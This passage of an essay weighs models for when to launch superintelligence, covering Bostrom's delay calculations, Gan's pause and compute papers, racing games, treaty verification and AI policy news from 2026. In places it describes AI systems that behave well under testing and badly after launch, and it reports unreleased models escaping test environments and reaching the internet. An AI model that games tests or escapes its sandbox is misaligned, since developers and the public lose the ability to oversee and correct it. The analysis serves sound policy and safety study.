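Suppose the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The first year of waiting lowers it to 45 percent, which adds five percent of 1,400 years, or 70 years, to a person's life expectancy. But she also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing the launch, which lowers her life expectancy by roughly 18 years. The gain is much larger than the loss, so waiting is clearly the better choice.

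The gain from waiting shrinks each year, because 10 percent of a smaller danger is a smaller improvement. The loss grows, because missing a launch matters more when it is more likely to succeed. The two balance after about 9.4 years, when the danger has fallen to about 19 percent. Launching then gives an average life expectancy of about 910 years from today, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. At the model's death rate, about one in five people now alive would die before the launch.

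People should launch once the danger falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This threshold does not depend on the starting danger, *p*₀, which affects only how long they should wait. Someone who starts at 95 percent should wait longer than someone who starts at 50 percent, but both should launch at 19 percent.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Launch when the danger reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
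|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 10% | None | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The longest waits come from a high starting danger and slow but steady progress. Waits are shorter when progress is fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because most people now alive would die before it made much difference.

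The 97 percent figure therefore applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If a decade of useful research is available, a person who counts only years of life should refuse to launch at any risk above 19 percent.

Changing what people value moves the launch date by a few years. Discounting later years of life by 3 percent a year lowers the acceptable danger from 19 to 15 percent and lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the acceptable danger rises to 25 percent and the wait falls to 6.7 years. But no improvement in the quality of life could raise the acceptable danger above about 34 percent at these rates, because a better life after launch makes people more eager to have it soon but also gives them more to lose if the launch fails.

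The death rate without superintelligence matters at least as much. If ordinary medicine and narrower AI tools halved it, the best wait in the main example would be about 15 years. If war or new weapons doubled it, the best wait would be about 4.3 years. Bostrom gives a more extreme case, in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will soon fall by 90 percent without superintelligence. They might then reasonably wait 50 years to launch it, since most of them could expect to live long enough to benefit. Aguirre's narrower tools would strengthen the case for delay in two ways, by saving lives directly and by giving researchers more time.

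The trade-off looks different for humanity as a whole. Bostrom credits Damon Binder with an earlier model, published in 2021, that compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the danger of extinction from other causes while people wait. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch in Binder's model is when the proportional improvement in safety equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

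If humanity's risk of extinction while it waits is 0.1 percent a year and the danger from superintelligence falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait until that danger is a little under 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, this takes about 38 years instead of 9.4. The wait is longer because a person is about 25 times as likely to die in a given year as humanity is to go extinct.

### If waiting does nothing

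As *r* approaches zero, the acceptable danger in Bostrom's formula rises to the now-or-never threshold of 97 percent. A temporary delay is then never the best choice. If the starting danger is below 97 percent, launching at once is best, and if it is above, never launching is best.

Someone who denies that research can make superintelligence any safer therefore has to argue either for building now or for never building. Yampolskiy does argue for never. On his guess that research might raise the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, a launch would give people at most 28 years on average, compared with 40 if they forgo it. A critic who doubts that research helps but puts the danger at 50 percent cannot use this model to justify a pause. (A pause might serve other purposes, such as giving the public time to consent, but the formula leaves those out.)

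Most people are probably unsure whether safety research helps. Suppose there is an even chance that it lowers the danger by 20 percent a year and an even chance that it does nothing. If the danger starts at 50 percent, the best wait in Bostrom's model is about 5.5 years, compared with 7.3 if the progress were certain. After that wait, the danger would be either about 15 percent or still 50 percent, and nobody could tell which.

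Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the chance of extinction, so the 10 percent a year in the main example is an assumption. If that chance is 50 percent today and research lowers it by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. At 5 percent a year, the best choice is to wait almost nine years. People who agree on the present danger can therefore disagree about whether to delay if they expect research to progress at different rates.

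### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research is also unlikely to progress at a steady rate. Until someone builds an advanced system, researchers have to work with weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the advanced system exists, because researchers could then examine it, test safeguards on it and use its abilities to speed up their work.

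He divides the period after the system becomes available into four stages. Progress is very fast for weeks or months, while researchers do things that were impossible before. It stays fast for perhaps another year, then returns to about its earlier pace for several years. After that, only fundamental research remains, and progress is very slow.

The earlier table shows why this pattern favors a short pause. Suppose the danger is 20 percent when the system first exists, halves over the next year, and then falls by only 5 percent a year. While the danger is halving, people should wait until it reaches 3 percent. Once progress slows, the acceptable danger rises to 32 percent and the actual danger is 10 percent, so they should launch. The pause ends because further research has become less useful, even though nobody has shown that the system is safe.

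In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. When people can also choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan often includes hurrying through the earlier work to reach the productive stage sooner. In one case, the launch comes after 1.3 years instead of five.

The argument assumes that researchers can study the system safely. In this model, all of the danger from AI comes at launch, and a finished system waiting in a laboratory harms nobody. If Yampolskiy is right that the system might escape before anyone tests it, people take much of the risk when they build it, and building it sooner brings that risk forward. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once such systems are near, for example because specialized AI spreads new weapons, but that danger is a reason to shorten the pause, not to build the system later.

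### Tests that can be wrong

Researchers might also learn something about how dangerous the finished system is, since a test might reduce the doubt even if none could remove it. Bostrom's most elaborate model includes such imperfect tests.

When the system first exists, its chance of causing extinction is one of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and the people in charge consider all seven equally likely. They run a test each time research has cut that chance by another fifth. The probability of failing a test equals the system's current chance of causing extinction, so a system with a 20 percent chance fails 20 percent of the time. After each result, the testers revise their probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

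The average danger starts at 50 percent. A single pass lowers that estimate to about 20 percent, and a single failure raises it to about 80. Three passes in a row lower it to about 9 percent, not counting any improvement in the system itself. That is useful information, but it falls far short of showing that the system is safe.

With tests available, people can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, they typically launch within a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous. Testing improves the expected result, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by making the launch safer. The improvement is small, partly because he modeled the tests as infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act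 on the results.

The assumption about failures is generous because a dangerous system might behave well whenever it recognized a test and badly only after launch. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, passing would be no evidence of safety, and people would again have to choose a date in advance.

### Limits on speed

In Bostrom's models, launch is a single event, but companies can develop and deploy a technology gradually. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes a firm that learns about its technology by doing, when a larger deployment reveals something that a smaller one did not, and by waiting, when a side effect takes time to appear. Learning by doing is risky because the firm cannot reverse the expansion, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

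The firm is more willing to gamble than the public, because it takes a disproportionate share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly how the firm learns or how large a gamble it would take. She wants the rule that gives the public the best worst-case result across all those possibilities.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. At each date, the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up, and she adjusts later caps as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and chooses its own pace. The right cap is the level the regulator would choose if she ran the technology herself.

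Their proof shows first that the regulator cannot guarantee more than this, because the firm may know nothing that she does not, and second that she does no worse if the firm knows more. A firm that stays below the cap has either seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping. Since it is more willing to gamble than the public is, a reason strong enough to hold it back is good enough for the public too. When the technology can take only a limited number of levels, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studied only learning by doing and recommended a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

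Whether learning about a technology's risks favors adopting it slowly depends on where the information comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a 2024 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society learns about the risks as time passes, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. A year later, the economist Joshua Gans found that faster adoption is generally better when the information comes from adoption itself. Ball's argument that people have to build superintelligence "to some extent" to find out whether it is safe assumes this second kind of learning.

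The speed limit depends more on probabilities than "worst case" suggests. The regulator starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, and only the firm's knowledge and motives are unknown. If the uncertainty were strictly unresolvable, neither acting nor waiting would teach her anything, so she would have no reason to change the cap over time.

But Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for a dangerous technology to become safe over time, for example through AI safety research, though this is less likely the further the firm has scaled it up. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in this version. So there can be a case for going slowly even if nobody learns anything about the danger, as long as the time makes the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how low the limit should be.

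### Promising both safety and speed

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed that regulators cap the existential risk each leading company may run in a month, perhaps at 1 percent. The group also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders halted, which limits how long they can delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise to respect both limits before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

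His scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. The regulator allows at most 12 months of extra delay. The cap on danger is about 5 percent a month for three companies combined.

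Without any safety research, the final system would exceed the cap about 57 times over, so researchers have to halve its danger almost six times. In the main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if the companies devote all their computing power to safety, so the work takes 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as this scenario assumes, 30 months are too few, and no rule can keep both promises.

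Gan's solution is to do the safety work first. The companies spend a year using all their computing power for safety research, then follow their original development schedule a year late. Because their computing power quadruples during that year, they can repeat the original development with one-eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. (The 75 percent assumes the main scenario's productivity, at which the plan's own risk would be only 2 percent.)

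Under this plan, the companies' customers lose 13 percent of the value that AI services would have given them over five years, and all of it in the first two. If the regulator could rule out productivity lower than in the main scenario, a plan with seven and a half months of initial research would be enough to keep both promises. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the remaining risk would be 8 percent.

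These figures look very favorable to waiting, but their inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the year's lead all come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the productivity of research to match the group's view that a strict safety regime would reduce the danger to about 40 percent. He notes that others have put the danger much lower, including AI researchers, whose median survey answers were 5 to 10 percent.

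The plan also depends on lessons from the first system protecting people from all the later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as the systems improved, the plan would fail even at the productivity assumed in the main scenario. The model also treats the danger as over once the final system is complete, which is questionable for a system that outperforms every human expert.

The monthly cap alone does not guarantee a lower chance of catastrophe. If the companies ran the maximum permitted danger for all 30 months, the chance would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. It is 8 percent instead because the safety work keeps the danger well below the cap most of the time.

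Gan also disagrees with Bostrom about when to pause. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as it exists, so pausing late means keeping a more dangerous system around. A year's pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting until the ninth month is better only if research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. Even then, waiting lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Bostrom's windfall could be larger than that, but it would have to outweigh the danger of keeping the system while researchers study it.

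If safety research yields nothing useful, slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that restricts development to a small share of computing power extends the 18 months to 30. The companies spend more time with each dangerous system, so the chance of catastrophe rises by about five percentage points.

An early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even when the research is useless. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so companies later move through the most dangerous stages faster. This result depends on the assumption that a large advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. People who worry about a sudden leap after a pause believe that speed does make it more dangerous.

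Some of the benefit does not require a delay. Gan's companion paper on computing power considers a case in which the companies take computing power from their customers and keep development on schedule. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If it starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

In both papers, the 12-month deadline represents a rival that would otherwise overtake the leaders. This rival never reacts to what the leaders do, but a real one might speed up when it saw them pause, or agree to pause as well.

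## If others build it anyway

A country that forgoes superintelligence may still suffer the catastrophe if a rival builds one. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the country builds superintelligence itself, *q* the probability if a rival does, and *s* the probability that a rival will build it if the country abstains. Abstaining then carries a risk of

*s* × *q*

Suppose that *p* is 20 percent and *q* is 30 percent, because the rival is less careful. If the rival is 80 percent likely to build, abstaining carries a risk of 24 percent, so building is safer. If the rival is only 50 percent likely to build, the risk of abstaining is 15 percent, so abstaining is safer. The two risks are equal when *s* is *p*/*q*, or two-thirds. (Maximin is little help here, since both options could end in catastrophe.)

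Counting the benefits lowers that threshold. On the earlier scale, a safe superintelligence is worth 100, life without superintelligence is worth 10, and an unsafe one is worth −1,000. With these values, the country should build if *s* is above 54 percent, assuming it would share fully in a rival's success. If a rival's success were worth nothing to it, the threshold would be 42 percent.

### An argument that both sides can use

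The rival can make the same calculation. If each country thinks that its own project carries a 20 percent risk and the other's 30 percent, at least one of them is wrong. A builder that is no safer than its rival cannot reduce the risk by going first. If both projects carry a 30 percent risk and the rival is 80 percent likely to build, building first raises the risk from 24 to 30 percent.

Each side will probably overrate itself, because its officials know their own precautions in detail and hardly anything about the other side's, and because they want to hear that they may go ahead. Even if all mistakes are honest, the risk grows with the number of developers. Suppose that five companies could build superintelligence, and that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its own would be safe enough. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one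 goes ahead by mistake. When any one actor can take a step alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

The calculation also assumes that building first stops the rival from building. If the rival were still 80 percent likely to build after the country's own successful launch, and the two risks were independent, the total risk would be about 39 percent. The argument therefore works only if the first superintelligence can prevent or contain the second. Perhaps it could, but other countries would fear a system able to shut down all their AI programs.

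That fear could raise *s*. The country needs to know how likely its rival is to build if it abstains, but nobody can observe that while the country is racing. A rival that is moving fast may be responding to the country's own program. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They note that in 2024 a US government commission proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and they warn that a race could lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could believe that it would win.

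Two governments deciding together face a different question, because between them they control *s*. If both abstain and nobody else can build superintelligence, the risk from it is zero. If both build, the risk is between 20 and 30 percent, or higher if they cut corners. So each might be right to build when acting alone, even though both would be safer if they agreed to abstain. The more rivals there are, the less one actor achieves by abstaining. With one rival that is 50 percent likely to build, *s* is 50 percent, and with three such rivals acting independently, it is 88 percent.

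### Racing as a game

In 2016, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published an early model of how competition erodes safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

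Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one is ahead by 0.2. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the trailing team will abandon every precaution rather than accept defeat. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.2 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If losing safely is half as good as winning safely, the trailing team would rather let a careful rival win than win recklessly. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. With no lead, neither team can take any precautions and still win, so disaster is certain.

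These percentages are not forecasts, and the model treats a disaster as no worse than total defeat, which is an odd assumption if the disaster is human extinction. But some of the behavior it describes has been observed in people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants responded to what their opponents had done in the previous round. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that one side's caution can encourage caution in the other.

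Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how competition among three companies affects the speed and risk of AI development. The companies in this model respond to one another, whereas his other papers represent a rival's lead as a fixed deadline. If they race, they complete his takeoff scenario in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

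The three companies race for two reasons. A catastrophe would destroy all of them, but each counts only its own loss when it speeds up. Each also hopes to win the market by arriving first, which matters more. If Gan removes the commercial contest first, over 90 percent of the difference in risk disappears. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without removing the contest, lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent.

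If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly, so this achieves much less than a common rule would. Gan assumed the 18-month race and worked out how strong the commercial incentive must be to produce it. His results explain a race of that speed but do not show that one is under way.

### When self-interest favors a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium say that no state would keep to one, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investments, shortly after the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out. Roussel and colleagues argue that the critics are right only if states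 think losing control would not be too harmful.

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins the race by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses is slower but perfectly safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. If the other state pauses, a state should pause too when

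*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Here *P* is its chance of winning if both pause, and *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is. If the other state races, pausing is best only when

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (*e*^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

The second threshold is higher than the first because a state that pauses alone will probably lose. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these results:

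| Assumptions | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Same, with more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

In the middle column, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so diplomacy can decide the outcome. In the last column, pausing is best even if the other state races, because winning is not worth the added danger.

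This changes if one state is clearly ahead. Suppose it has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, with the other assumptions as in the first row. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races, because a gamble is its only real hope of winning. Both pause only when *C* is above 3.6. Staying far ahead may therefore make the leader more willing to pause and its rival less willing.

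Analysts also disagree about the size of *W*. Some whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that a superintelligence could locate an enemy's submarines and neutralize its nuclear weapons. Others expect countermeasures to work, or spies to erase any lead quickly. If the second group is right, losing the race would be less harmful and a moratorium would be easier to sustain.

Whether *C* is high enough depends on values as well as evidence about AI. If a safe win is worth 100, domination by a rival 0 and extinction −1,000, *C* is 10, and evenly matched states should pause in every row. If extinction is no worse than domination, *C* is 0, and they should race. A government that counts only its present citizens could be much closer to the second case.

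The pause in this model is also much more attractive than forgoing superintelligence, because when both states pause, one of them still wins safely. If nobody can ever show superintelligence to be safe, nobody can promise the states a safe win. Suppose that a permanent ban leaves each state with a tenth of the value of a safe win, and that a state that breaks the ban is sure to win. Each state would then keep to the ban only if *C* were at least 5, compared with 1.6 for the pause in the first row.

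Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. Over 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and 61 percent of Americans told a Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI poses risks to humanity. Later that year, 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and several went on to found AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of growing concern up to 2024, but worrying about a danger is not the same as ranking it above losing to China. One of their examples, the Biden administration's order on AI safety, has since been revoked by his successor. (Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.)

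### How a ban can backfire

A treaty could make superintelligence less likely and still increase the risk, because the people who broke it might be the least careful. Suppose a treaty cuts *s* from 80 to 30 percent, but a secret project has no outside reviewers and few safety researchers, so *q* rises from 30 to 60 percent. The risk falls from 24 to 18 percent. If *q* rose to 90 percent instead, the risk would be 27 percent, higher than without the treaty. Bostrom warns in his abstract that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".

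Governments would also be tempted to exempt their armed forces. A ban with that exemption would stop companies, which outsiders can question, but leave the most secretive programs running. Other governments would have to assume the worst about those programs and might start their own.

Whoever does the enforcing gains a great deal of power. An agency that licenses data centers and inspects research would know more about AI than anyone else, and if it ran the only permitted project, it would have the monopoly that Ball fears. Smaller countries might object to the United States and China deciding for everyone, the way the nuclear powers do when they keep weapons they deny to others. The objection is fair, but those two countries are also the most likely to win a race, in which smaller countries would share the danger without having a say.

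A temporary ban may also become permanent. If it ends only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, a few determined skeptics could keep it in place for decades. Bostrom notes that the treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares has no end date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world build it safely.

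### Counting chips

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments could check whether others were keeping to it. Training an advanced AI system takes data centers, electricity and huge numbers of specialized chips. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect computing power on this scale, monitor it and tell whether it is being used to train a system or to serve customers. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, visit the data centers that bought them and check how they were being used.

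Gan's racing model gives a rough idea of what this might achieve. Its companies start with some computing power, double it every six months and finish in 18 months. By the same formula, a secret project with a tenth of one company's starting power, and no way to get more, would need about eight years, which gives inspectors that long to find it. But the estimate assumes that nobody discovers a much more efficient method, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, though that ban would be far harder to police.

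Chips are also easier to count if they come from a few known suppliers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips that Washington still lets it buy, because it is trying to make its own. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is probably many years behind. American export controls slow China down for now, but they also encourage it to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot see into. Verification would then depend on China's consent, just as nuclear inspections depend on the consent of the inspected country.

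### What companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 suggest that *s* can change, though so far only slightly. If it were fixed, no company would slow down except by accident, and nobody would follow one that did.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, another of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape, and it fixed the weaknesses they found.

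These fixes followed particular failures. Amodei called for broader measures in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the essay's three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek a global agreement, especially with China. The second step might need an exemption from antitrust law, and the third would have to deal with secret cheating.

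The first formal industry-wide response was weaker. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster as it did before.

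In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision, and the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

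Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead over China, but Anthropic could easily lose its place among American companies. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, though they had fallen the week before.

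Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports their warning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. This is a bigger concession than a delay, because alignment research could not solve the problem. Amodei wants Congress to let the government halt dangerous models, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. The Business Times says Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made a safety law more likely.

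A company that announces a delay and asks for a law to bind its rivals behaves much as Gan's model predicts. It expects to achieve little by holding back alone and a lot through a common rule. Without such a rule, a company deciding alone should assume that somebody else will build whatever it does not. Its case for building then rests almost entirely on being safer than its rivals. OpenAI's escaped models are a reason to distrust any company's own judgment of whether it is safer.

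### Washington and Beijing

The US government has so far refused to set a common rule. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said he opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. He also called the technology "almost completely good", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

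His administration is nevertheless talking to China. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that only the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

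In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement might prevent a war that neither side wants, but it does not restrict what either may build. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the agreement, but that American companies had to keep their lead. That same week, the US government tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers.

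These talks do little to lower *s* directly, but they could make it easier to lower later. An incident channel and shared testing methods would help each government learn what the other fears, which matters most if both would pause once they trusted each other. Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The United States has not offered to limit its own AI development, so nobody knows whether China would accept limits in return.
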